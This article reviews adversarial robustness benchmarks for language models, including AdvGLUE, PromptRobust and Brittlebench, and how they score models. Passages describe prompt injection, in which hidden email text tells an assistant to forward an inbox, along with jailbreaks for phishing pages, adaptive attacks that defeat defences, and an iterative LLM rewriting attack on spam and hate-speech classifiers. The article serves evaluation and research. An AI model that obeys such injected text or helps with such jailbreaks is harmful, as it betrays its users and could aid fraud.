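# Benchmarks for the adversarial robustness of language models, and the tasks they leave out

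## What a robustness benchmark measures

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of how much worse a machine learning model performs when someone deliberately alters its input. For a language model, the change, called a perturbation, may be a misspelt word, a synonym, a reworded sentence or an extra sentence at the end. If the model then fails even though the correct answer is the same, the altered input is an adversarial example.

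Most of the early work dealt with images. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) traces the subject within deep learning to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that optimised changes to an input could mislead a neural network. One reason to run such tests is that real attackers exist, such as spammers who gain when a message slips past a filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that adversarial tests can find rare failures that random tests miss. A system that fails on one input in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random tests, but an adversary who searches for the failure may find it. The paper also treats the tests as a measure of the gap between machines and people, since a perturbation can reduce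 a model's accuracy from superhuman to the level of guessing.

### The five parts

A robustness benchmark has five parts: a threat model, a task with its data, a perturbation method, a check that the perturbation hasn't changed the correct answer, and a scoring rule.

The threat model specifies what the attacker wants, can change and can see. An attacker may want any error or only a particular one. A virus writer, for example, wants a detector to classify the virus as harmless. The threat model must limit what the attacker can change, because otherwise he could replace a positive review with a negative one, and the model would be right to change its answer. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, on the security principle that a defence should not depend on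 the secrecy of its design. Outsiders often cannot test commercial language models this way because they have only black-box access.

The task and its data usually come from an existing benchmark. AdvGLUE, introduced in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), takes its items from a well-known collection of language-understanding tasks. The model's result on the unaltered items is the clean score, and the other measurements depend on it. The perturbation method can then alter characters, words or whole sentences in the items, by program or by hand. It can also leave the data unchanged and alter the instruction that tells the model what to do, as *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does.

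The next step is to check for meaning preservation, the requirement that a perturbed input still calls for the same answer as the original. Without this check, a benchmark can penalise a model for a correct answer. For example, deleting "not" from the review "I would not call this film dull" makes the review negative, so a model that switches from positive to negative is correct. Finally, a scoring rule turns the model's outputs into a number.

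### The formal definition

Zhu and colleagues write an attack on a single item as a maximisation:

max over δ in C of L( f(x + δ), y )

Here x is the original input, say a film review, and y is its correct answer, say "positive". The perturbation is δ, and C is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The model is f, so f(x + δ) is its answer to the altered review. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The attacker searches C for the δ that maximizes the loss. The plus sign means literal addition for images, one number per pixel, but for text it is shorthand for making the edit.

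Carlini and colleagues average this worst case over all the items in a benchmark. They count an altered input x′ only if its distance from the original, D(x, x′), stays under a small budget ε. For an image, that might mean that no pixel changes by more than ε. They assume that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

In text, the size of an edit is not a reliable guide to whether the correct answer stays the same. Deleting "not" removes only three letters but can reverse the answer, while a paraphrase can change most of the words and preserve it. The formula uses the same correct answer y before and after the edit, so it makes sense only if every edit in C preserves that answer. For text, checking that the answer is preserved is therefore part of defining the attack, rather than a later step in cleaning the data.

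The maximisation is also infeasible in practice. If a review has twenty words and each has five acceptable synonyms, there are 6 to the power of 20 versions of it, or about 3.7 quadrillion, not counting typos. Attack programs try a tiny fraction of these. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the known attacks on image classifiers as attempts to solve the maximisation. A score under attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If one attack brings accuracy down to 54%, the true worst case is 54% or lower, and if an attack doesn't lower accuracy at all, the attack may just be weak.

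### Two ways to score the damage

Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, gets 90 of 100 reviews right. After someone perturbs the reviews it gets 54 right. It has lost 36 points. The performance drop rate, a measure that Zhu and colleagues introduced, is the share of the clean score that the attack removed:

1 − 54/90 = 0.40

They prefer the ratio to the plain difference because tasks use different metrics and models start from different scores. The same formula works with accuracy on reviews and with BLEU on translations (BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation).

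The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the failure the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues calculate it only over the items the model got right before the attack, since an answer that is already wrong doesn't need attacking. If all 36 new errors come from the 90 reviews the classifier first got right, the rate is 36/90, again 40%.

The two figures agree here only because the perturbations corrected no wrong answers. If they had instead broken 40 right answers and corrected 4 wrong ones, the classifier would still score 54 and its performance drop rate would still be 0.40, but the attack success rate would be 40/90, or 44%. An attacker who found the worst perturbation for each review would never correct an answer, because leaving the review unchanged would always be an option. Real benchmarks can correct answers because they apply whatever perturbation their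 method produces. Zhu and colleagues allow for negative drop rates, where the attack improved the score. Papers also differ over the denominator of the attack success rate. Some count any change of answer as a success, whether or not the original answer was right.

The drop rate is the fraction of a classifier's right answers that it loses under attack, so it doesn't show how accurate the classifier was to begin with. A classifier that falls from 90 correct reviews to 54 has a drop rate of 0.40. One that falls from 60 to 48 has a drop rate of 0.20, but it gets fewer reviews right under attack. Anyone choosing between the two needs both the clean score and the attacked score.

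### Three things called adversarial robustness

The review example concerns task quality, meaning that the model should do its job as well on a perturbed input as on the original. Adversarial robustness now also covers resistance to prompt injection and to jailbreaks. An assistant that sorts and summarises someone's email could fail in all three ways. Its task quality suffers if a sender's odd spelling makes it file an urgent message as junk. In a prompt injection, a message might contain hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant should ignore that text and carry on with what its user asked for. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and disguises a request for, say, a fake banking page so that the model will write it. The model should refuse.

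Prompt injections and jailbreaks call for a different kind of test. The attacker does not need to keep the change to the input small, and Schwinn and colleagues note that attacks on language models in general have no limit on distance from the original input. A jailbreak test also has no clean score in the ordinary sense, because the model should refuse the request even without an attack. The main measure is therefore the attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets the model to answer.

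Robustness benchmarks measure several different quantities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critique a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same model. The first method got 392 responses per request, from which a program picked the most promising, while the second got one. A model that complies with a request one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of complying at least once in 392 tries. The same team also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to a small chat model, 50 times each with very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, though with a different judge of success.

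The measured success rate also depends on the judge's errors, so two models that are equally vulnerable to the attacks can get different scores. Suppose half of the attacks truly succeed against each model. On the first model's outputs, the judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures. On the second's, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

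Papers define robustness differently. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, include typos, paraphrases, prompt injection and jailbreaks under one definition. Zhu and colleagues distinguish their work, which imitates ordinary users' mistakes, from safety work. *AgentHijack* (2026), a test of models that operate a computer, reserves "adversarial robustness" for behaviour on high-risk tasks such as illegal acts. A claim that a model is "robust" is therefore hard to use without knowing which threat model it assumes.

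Adversarial robustness also differs from robustness to ordinary noise, such as the typos of a hurried customer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a study of image classifiers, defines corruption robustness as average performance over typical disturbances and adversarial robustness as performance under the worst disturbance allowed. The same typo can occur in both cases. If a review has a hundred possible typos and exactly one of them flips the classifier's answer, the classifier scores 99% on that review against noise and zero against an adversary.

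Robustness benchmarks also test models on unfamiliar data, which researchers call out-of-distribution data. These inputs come unaltered from a different population than the training data, as when a classifier trained on film reviews has to judge reviews of hearing aids. Because the items have no original versions to compare against, a lower score may only mean that the new items are harder. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness, but it puts very long inputs in the first category and invented facts in the second, so the categories are less distinct than its headings suggest.

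### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set, such as AdvGLUE, is a benchmark whose attacked inputs are written once and reused for every model. Reusing the inputs saves work and makes scores comparable across models. Its weakness is that the inputs were chosen to fool earlier models. Zhang and colleagues add that the test may have leaked into the large amount of text that language models train on.

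An adaptive attack is one that the tester searches for anew against the particular model or defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks central to evaluating any defence and think tests without them are "of very limited utility". Later results on language models support this view. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none held up against attacks built to defeat it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small open model, defences that let through few of the benchmark's fixed injections let through up to 50.0% once the attacker could watch the results and revise. That paper proposes a competing defence, so it is not a disinterested source, but its result agrees with that of Nasr and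 colleagues.

Both experiments concern security, where it is fair to assume a determined attacker. A fixed test set may be enough to show whether a classifier copes with everyday misspellings. Results from adaptive attacks are also harder to compare, because they depend on how much effort the attacker put in. Failing a fixed test set is real evidence of weakness, but passing one is only weak evidence of strength.

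### Labels and free text

In a classification task, such as sentiment analysis or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the answer comes from a fixed list of labels. Summarization and translation are generation tasks, where the answer is free text and many versions are acceptable.

When the correct output is a label, it is simple to check whether a perturbation preserved the meaning and to score the model. Testers can show a perturbed review to several people and ask whether it is positive or negative. If most of them give the original label, the correct answer has not changed, and the model is scored on whether its label matches. Both steps are harder for free text. If someone adds a sentence to a news article and asks for a summary, the correct summary changes only if the new sentence is important enough to include, and sensible readers can disagree about that. The model may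 also word its summary differently after the perturbation without making it worse, and a simple comparison of the two texts cannot distinguish a harmless rewording from a new mistake. Schwinn and colleagues note that, for harmful outputs, the usual distance measures miss meaning, so testers rely on human raters, who disagree, or on another model as judge, which introduces its own errors.

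## How the main classification test sets are built

AdvGLUE takes its name and its items from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Wang and colleagues used five of them:

| Task | What the model decides | Labels | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | positive, negative | 1,420 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | equivalent, not equivalent | 422 |
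| MNLI | How a claim relates to a passage | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 1,864 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | true, false | 968 |
| RTE | Whether a claim follows from a news or Wikipedia text | entailment, not entailment | 304 |

MNLI, QNLI and RTE are natural language inference tasks, in which the model judges how one text relates to another. One MNLI item pairs a passage about a woman who shows a badge under her coat with the claim that the coat covered her knees. The passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the label is neutral.

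Wang and colleagues' benchmark leaves out GLUE's task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, because no well-defined automatic attack existed for it. A typo or a clumsy synonym can change the right answer in that task.

### Fourteen ways to alter a text

The team collected 14 attack methods. Five of them change individual words. TextBugger finds the words that matter most to a model's answer and misspells them, for example by changing "foolish" to "fo01ish". TextFooler replaces important words with others that have similar word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. BERT-ATTACK uses the language model BERT to suggest replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. SememePSO takes its replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and searches for the most damaging combination. CompAttack combines these strategies.

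Another five methods work on whole sentences. SCPN and T3 rewrite a sentence's structure, and AdvFever applies fixed templates that should preserve the meaning. StressTest and CheckList add irrelevant material, such as the phrase "and true is true" or a random web address. The last four sources are examples that people wrote or produced from expert templates, including two older datasets, adversarial SQuAD and ANLI.

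A word-changing program needs a stand-in model to attack, called the surrogate model, because it works by trying changes and measuring their effect on the answer. For AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues used BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models as surrogates. In one item, misspelling "bubble" as "bybble" in a favourable film review changed the answer of all three from positive to negative.

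### From successful attack to test item

The attacks started from GLUE's public, labelled development sets. They looked very strong at first. TextFooler, for instance, changed the surrogate models' answers on 95% of the film reviews that those models had classified correctly. The team then applied several filters to the successful attacks.

The first filter kept only attacks that were found on one surrogate model and also fooled the other two. The second limited how much an attack could change the text. Word-level attacks could alter at most 15% of the words. For rewritten sentences, the filter kept the versions closest in meaning to the original, as estimated by the program BERTScore.

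Finally, five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. An example was kept only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Only workers who had labelled at least 85% of a practice batch correctly could take part.

Here is what happened to every 100 successful word-level attacks, rounded to whole numbers:

| Task | Did not fool the other surrogates | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Survived |
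|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| MNLI | 41 | 39 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| RTE | 56 | 21 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| QNLI | 64 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| QQP | 51 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

At most 10% of the adversarial examples survived filtering. Wang and colleagues' own breakdown shows that most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator, so it doesn't support their description of these examples as attacks that changed the meaning or misled the annotators. An attack that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a valid test of BERT, though it is less useful in a benchmark for many models. Annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw, depending on the task.

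### What happens without the human check

That rejection rate is still a serious problem for any benchmark that relies on automatic filters alone. For more than half of the examples that passed the first two filters, annotators either disagreed about the right answer or agreed on a different one. The share with a clearly different answer runs from 18% for film reviews to 31% for duplicate questions. If these examples had been published unchecked, a model that read every item exactly as the annotators did would have lost that many points, and the loss would have counted as a lack of robustness.

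Annotators also agreed very little before the filtering. On QNLI, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.11 before filtering and 0.44 after.

The exact percentages may not carry over to other benchmarks, because the transfer filter probably raises the share of invalid examples. An edit that changes the correct answer should make every competent model change its answer too, so it passes the filter easily. A benchmark without the filter might have fewer invalid examples. But Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only 65.5% of the examples from one attack were valid, which would leave more than a third with wrong labels.

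Some AdvGLUE items are also flawed. In one QQP item, an attack changed "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?". The other question in the pair is about learning MMA at 24, so the two now seem to mean the same thing, but the label is still "not equivalent".

Wang and colleagues also left the added distractions and the human-written examples out of the vote, considering them valid by construction or already checked. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or 35%.

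### Adversarial SQuAD and ANLI

Jia and Liang published adversarial SQuAD in 2017 as a test of reading comprehension. In the original SQuAD, a system has to find the answer to a question in a given paragraph. For the adversarial version, they ended the paragraph with an added sentence that shares words with the question and looks like an answer to it but isn't. A system that relies on matching words may pick its answer from the added sentence.

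AdvGLUE has no task in which a model writes or extracts an answer, so Wang and colleagues converted this material to the format of QNLI. They paired each question with its distracting sentence. The model has to classify whether the sentence answers the question, and the correct label is always "no". One item pairs a question about the day the Super Bowl took place with a sentence that gives the date of the "Champ Bowl".

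The conversion made scoring simple but changed the task. The original requires a model to find the right answer in a text that also contains a wrong one, whereas AdvGLUE gives it only the wrong one to reject. The 57 converted items are therefore weak evidence of how well a model answers questions when its source contains misleading text.

ANLI began as an inference dataset, so it needed no such conversion. Its annotators tried to write sentences that the current best model would mislabel. The researchers then trained a stronger model on those sentences, and the annotators tried to fool that one. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe three such rounds of increasing difficulty. One item pairs a short biography of a Slovakian model who has appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia* with the claim that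 she lives in Italy. The right label is neutral, but a system that associates the magazine with the country may choose a different one.

People wrote the ANLI items from scratch, so there is no clean score for comparison, and a low score is as ambiguous as a low score on out-of-distribution data. In AdvGLUE's first results, DeBERTa, the best model overall, got 75% of the items with typos right but only 23% of the ANLI items.

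### The first scores

Wang and colleagues highlighted ELECTRA, whose average score fell from 93.16 on GLUE to 41.69 on AdvGLUE, a relative drop of 55%. DeBERTa scored highest on AdvGLUE, with 60.86, down from 92.67 on GLUE.

These numbers overstate how often an attack succeeds on an ordinary input. The team kept word-level and rewritten items only if they had already fooled three models. The GLUE average also comes from the full development sets rather than the originals of the AdvGLUE items, so the gap between the two averages reflects both the alterations and the selection of hard cases. ELECTRA got only 23% right on RTE, far worse than guessing between its two labels. This is possible because the filters kept examples that models tend to get wrong.

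### AdvGLUE++

Two years later, *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, applied AdvGLUE to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It reports accuracy on both the altered items and the corresponding originals, which makes its comparison cleaner than the one for ELECTRA. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4 got 78.41% of the altered items right, about ten points less than on the originals. GPT-3.5 got 67.37%. The best earlier model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard had scored 65.77%, almost 27 points less than on the originals. GPT-4 made no mistakes on the adversarial SQuAD items, where a large version of BERT had been right 11% of the time. Warning the models in the prompt that someone might have tampered with the text made no clear difference.

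The team suspected that attacks built for BERT might be too weak for these models, so it created AdvGLUE++. It used the same five tasks and five word-level methods to attack three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The original attacks target the scores that a BERT classifier's final layer gives each label. A chat model writes its answer as text, so the new attacks target the probability that it will write the label word.

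On the items generated against Alpaca, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 55.64% and GPT-3.5's to 49.23%. GPT-4 had been wrong on about 20% of AdvGLUE's word-level items, and was now wrong on about 41%.

There are two possible explanations for the increase. One is that attacks transfer better between similar models, and Alpaca, which was trained on text from GPT-3.5, resembles the GPT models more than BERT does. The other is that more of the new items have wrong labels. *DecodingTrust* describes a human vote for AdvGLUE but mentions none in its account of how AdvGLUE++ was made. The QQP results make the second explanation plausible. GPT-4 scored 92% on AdvGLUE's duplicate questions and 23% on the ones generated against Alpaca. Replacing one word in a question can easily make it a different question, and QQP was also the task on which AdvGLUE's annotators most often chose a new label. Some of the GPT-4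 answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct.

GPT-4 did better on all three sets of AdvGLUE++ film reviews than on AdvGLUE's, so the new attacks were not harder on every task. Only a human check of the new items could establish how much of the overall drop is real weakness.

### How a fixed test set ages

Critics anticipated part of this problem before GPT-4 existed, arguing that if the items are the ones that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, a new model can top the leaderboard just by making different mistakes. Wang and colleagues replied that ELECTRA, which was not among the surrogates, scored lower on AdvGLUE than RoBERTa (41.69 against 50.21). That is a fair answer for models of the same generation. It doesn't show that the items stay hard for models with a different design and far more training data, and GPT-4's result on the adversarial SQuAD items suggests that some of them don't.

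Wang and colleagues also took precautions against the leaks into training data that Zhang and colleagues warn of. They published only 738 items and kept the 4,978 test items secret, so developers had to upload a model to a server to get a score. But the original GLUE items are public, and so are their labels. Since an attack is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, a model that has memorised a review and its label from GLUE could label the altered review correctly without coping with the alteration. Secrecy is also harder to maintain with commercial models, because testers have to send the hidden items to the company that owns the model. Leakage is therefore possible, but a model's score doesn't show whether leakage has raised it.

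Scores on a fixed test can also change as models are updated. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of several models on GLUE and AdvGLUE items, along with altered instructions from Zhu and colleagues. Newer versions were not reliably more robust. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.189 on unaltered film reviews, against 0.874 and 0.742 for the versions before and after it. It often did not follow the required answer format, so a large part of its apparent failure was unrelated to attacks. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 did worse than its predecessors on most of the tasks.

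Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 every week from January 2024 under its general name, which OpenAI can point to any version. Scores on several tasks shifted abruptly between 12 and 19 February because, according to OpenAI's release notes, the company had switched the name from the June version to a new January version on 16 February. A robustness score published for "GPT-3.5" the week before was therefore for a different model from the one now under that name. GPT-4's scores stayed stable in the same kind of weekly testing, so this doesn't happen with every model, but a score means little without an exact version and a date.

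Even the choice of label words can matter. On QNLI, Liu and colleagues found that some Llama models got the meaning right but did not produce the exact label. The label "not_entailment" complicated the scoring because it takes five tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. *DecodingTrust* reports a similar problem with GPT-4, which sometimes called a film review neutral when the prompt allowed only positive and negative. The classifiers of 2021 could not make this error because they could only choose from a fixed list of labels.

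### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both test sets. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on a platform that combines 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. The platform's adversarial robustness score averages a model's results on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Gemini 3 scored 77.2, the open model Gemma4-31B 75.2, GPT-5 71.6 and Grok 4.1 68.3. Claude 4.5 scored 61.6, slightly below the much older GPT-4o at 62.6.

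These scores are surprisingly close to those of 2023. Averaging GPT-4's AdvGLUE score with the mean of its three AdvGLUE++ scores gives about 69. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different prompts and items, but if it is roughly right, GPT-5 is only a few points ahead of a model more than two years older. Perhaps models have hardly become more robust to altered text, or perhaps the test sets contain enough wrong or ambiguous labels that even a perfect reader would score far below 100. The ranking doesn't include scores on the unaltered text, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

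In the same study, one open model's robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after developers trained it to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a process known as distillation. Deniz and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes a model overconfident, so that small changes to the input lead it to the wrong answer. As evidence, they compared the original and distilled models on 50 altered film reviews and found that their internal states were almost unrelated.

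Four of the five tasks have only two labels, so a model that guessed would get nearly half the items right. A score of 2.6 is so low that the scoring program probably couldn't use many of the answers, as with the November version of GPT-3.5. The comparison of internal states doesn't rule this out, because it used only altered reviews. It shows that distillation changed the model a great deal, but not that the alterations caused the failures.

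Researchers also use AdvGLUE++ to compare versions of a single model. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used three of its tasks to test models they had compressed to save memory, and report that compression generally improved robustness. They measured robustness as the difference in accuracy between clean and altered items, which can also shrink if compression lowers accuracy on the clean items.

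Other researchers write new attacks for each model instead of reusing old items, though they mostly keep to classification. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four tasks: detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In the more elaborate of their two methods, one language model explains why the target gave the correct label, a second turns the explanation into instructions for getting around it, and a third follows them to rewrite the text. Another model checks that the new text is still similar to the original. The attack is adaptive because, if the target still labels the text correctly, the process starts again with that feedback, up to eight times.

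The method fooled GPT-4o on roughly half of the spam messages and nearly all of the hate speech. An older method, in which a language model makes typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without such feedback, almost never worked on either target. This is further evidence that the kinds of changes in AdvGLUE have become much less effective, at least on tasks like these.

One weakness of the high success rates is that a language model judged whether the meaning had survived, whereas AdvGLUE used human annotators. When Sultana and colleagues read the output of their simpler method on the spam datasets, they found that many of the texts that fooled Llama were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, yet the model checking them had rated them as highly similar. A spam message cut down to a harmless fragment may no longer be spam, in which case a filter is right to let it through.

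## Tests that alter the instruction instead of the text

In AdvGLUE, the attacker edits the review or question that the model has to label. PromptRobust, which Zhu and colleagues first released in 2023 as PromptBench, instead edits the prompt, the instruction that tells the model what to do with that text. A company that sorts a million reviews will probably reuse one instruction for all of them, so a typo in the instruction can affect every answer rather than just one.

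The formula changes accordingly:

max over δ in C of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y )

P is the instruction, δ is the edit, and [P + δ, x] is the edited instruction followed by an item x. The sum covers every item in the dataset, so the attacker must use the same edit for all of them. Any wrong answers that the edit corrects count against it.

The search takes a lot of compute, because testing one candidate edit means running the model on the whole dataset, and finding an adversarial prompt took about 100 such runs on average. Zhu and colleagues therefore used samples of the datasets. They also tested GPT-4 with the prompts they had found by attacking ChatGPT, instead of attacking GPT-4 directly.

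A program searched for the typos and synonyms that did the most damage, so the results overstate the harm from a typical careless instruction, even though the edits are presented as imitations of ordinary users' mistakes.

### The seven attacks

Most of the attack methods also appear in AdvGLUE. Zhu and colleagues illustrate them with an instruction that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer":

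| Level | Attack | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructor" becomes "instructorr" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | "answer" becomes "answex" |
| Word | TextFooler | "answer" becomes "address" |
| Word | BertAttack | "answer" becomes "sum" |
| Sentence | CheckList | adds a random string, "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentence | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | the whole instruction becomes "Compute the result of" |

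For the semantic attack, GPT-4 wrote versions of the instruction in Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, and Google Translate then converted them back into English.

The benchmark has eight tasks and 13 datasets. Eight datasets come from GLUE and cover sentiment, grammar, duplicate sentences and inference. The ninth, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The other four require free-text answers: SQuAD v2 for reading comprehension, two translation sets, and a set of mathematics problems.

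For each dataset the team wrote ten instructions that describe the task and ten that give the model a role, such as "sentiment analysis tool". It tried each one with and without three worked examples, and kept the best three of each of the four kinds. Twelve instructions and seven attacks make 84 adversarial prompts per model and dataset. Five directly attacked models and 13 datasets would give 5,460, but Vicuna and Llama 2 produced meaningless output on the four free-text sets. Leaving those out removes 672 and gives the published total of 4,788. (A footnote in the paper subtracts three times too many, but the total is right.)

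### The human check

Five evaluators compared 100 adversarial prompts with their originals and judged at least 85% of them acceptable. This check only estimated how many prompts were unacceptable and left them in the main results, so it is a weaker safeguard than AdvGLUE's vote, which removed examples that annotators rejected.

The evaluators were also fairly lenient. They rejected a prompt that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'", but they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with". In the table above, the prompt altered by TextFooler is a request for a problem's "address". Many people would guess what the writer meant, but it would also be reasonable for a model to ask for clarification.

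Zhu and colleagues also recalculated the results without the unacceptable prompts. TextFooler's average drop rate fell from 0.31 to 0.29 and BertAttack's from 0.33 to 0.31, so the unacceptable prompts don't explain most of the drop. But CheckList's average rose from 0.12 to 0.16, although the evaluators hadn't judged CheckList's prompts, so the two sets of results must differ in some other way too.

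### What the averages hide

In the July 2024 version of the paper, the average loss from word-level attacks is 39% in the introduction and 33% in the results section, while the table of attacks lists 0.31 for TextFooler and 0.33 for BertAttack. The table is the better source because it breaks the result down by dataset, but its averages are not plain means. A plain mean of the 13 dataset figures is 0.34 for TextFooler and 0.35 for BertAttack. Averaging over the six models instead gives 0.39 and 0.43, because Vicuna and Llama 2, which are very fragile, then make up a third of the total.

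The missing entries for those two models cause a bigger problem. The four free-text sets hold only 559 of the 6,751 samples, about 8%, and the two most fragile models have no results on any of them. Here are the average drop rates, split by type of task:

| Model | Nine sets with fixed answers | Four free-text sets | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
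| T5-large | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | none | 0.51 |
| Vicuna | 0.69 | none | 0.69 |

Among the four models with both kinds of result, tasks with fixed answers are less fragile on average than free-text ones (0.11 against 0.14). Averaging every entry in the table makes the fixed-answer tasks look about twice as fragile (0.27 against 0.14), because the other models lack one kind of result.

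The very high drop rates of Vicuna and Llama 2 are also hard to interpret. Vicuna averaged 21% accuracy on unaltered film reviews, where guessing between the two labels would average 50%. It evidently had trouble answering in the required form, and altering the instruction made that worse.

The drop rate also becomes unstable when the clean score is low, because the clean score is its denominator. When the team gave Vicuna BertAttack prompts built against T5-large, the average drop rate was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, this average means the attack more than doubled Vicuna's score.

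Format problems may also explain an extreme result for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues combined altered instructions with AdvGLUE's altered items. GPT-4 got 67% of the AdvGLUE items right with clean instructions and 11% with instructions altered by TextFooler. On RTE, which has two labels, it got none right. A confused model would still get some right by luck, so GPT-4 was probably giving answers outside the permitted labels, or following an instruction that no longer asked for those labels.

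Adding worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop rate from about 0.33 to 0.21. The examples probably help because they show the task and the answer format, so the model can recover both when the instruction is damaged.

### Why the metrics don't mix

The benchmark scores classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1 (which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) and translation by BLEU. The drop rate corrects for different starting scores, but a lost point still means something different in each metric.

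Suppose the number of reviews a classifier labels correctly falls from 90 to 72, and a translation model's BLEU score falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Both have a drop rate of 0.20. In the first case, 18 more reviews have the wrong label. In the second, we can't tell from the BLEU score whether every translation became slightly worse, a few turned into nonsense, or the model chose good synonyms that the reference translation doesn't contain.

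The two scales also have different floors. A classifier reduced to guessing between two labels still gets about half of them right, so if it started at 90% its drop rate is only 0.44. A useless translation shares almost no word sequences with the reference, so its drop rate is close to 1. An average over both kinds of task has no clear meaning, because a drop rate of 0.4 may be a total failure in classification and a partial one in translation.

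Before any attack, ChatGPT solved 21 of the 160 problems in the mathematics set, or about 13%. Its drop rate of 0.33 there means it lost seven of those problems, yet that rate counts as much in ChatGPT's overall average as the result on the film reviews. It would be better to report the clean and attacked scores for each task in that task's own metric, and to compare only models that attempted the same tasks.

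### Rewording the questions

Later studies altered the whole input rather than the instruction alone. In a multiple-choice exam, the question is both the instruction and the text, so there is less reason to separate the two.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice sets, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other two test school mathematics and coding. The edits were of four kinds: changing words (typos, splits, extra spaces), padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, adding material such as a persona, and paraphrasing. A language model checked samples of every kind of edit, and three experts checked the edits most likely to damage the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information.

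The team's main idea is to separate two reasons why a model's results vary. Some questions are harder than others, and some wordings of the same question are harder than others. They record 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and split the variance:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question

The brittleness score is the share of the total variation in a model's correctness attributed to wording. Two models with 50% accuracy can have different scores. If a model gets the same half of the questions right in every wording, its brittleness is 0. If it gets every question right in half of its wordings, its brittleness is 1. Because the team ran each test only once, random variation in the models' answers also counts as brittleness, so they treat the share attributed to wording as an upper bound.

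Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The next table gives, for each category of edit, the accuracy points lost under the worst edit in that category, averaged over the six multiple-choice sets:

| Model | Words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
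| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
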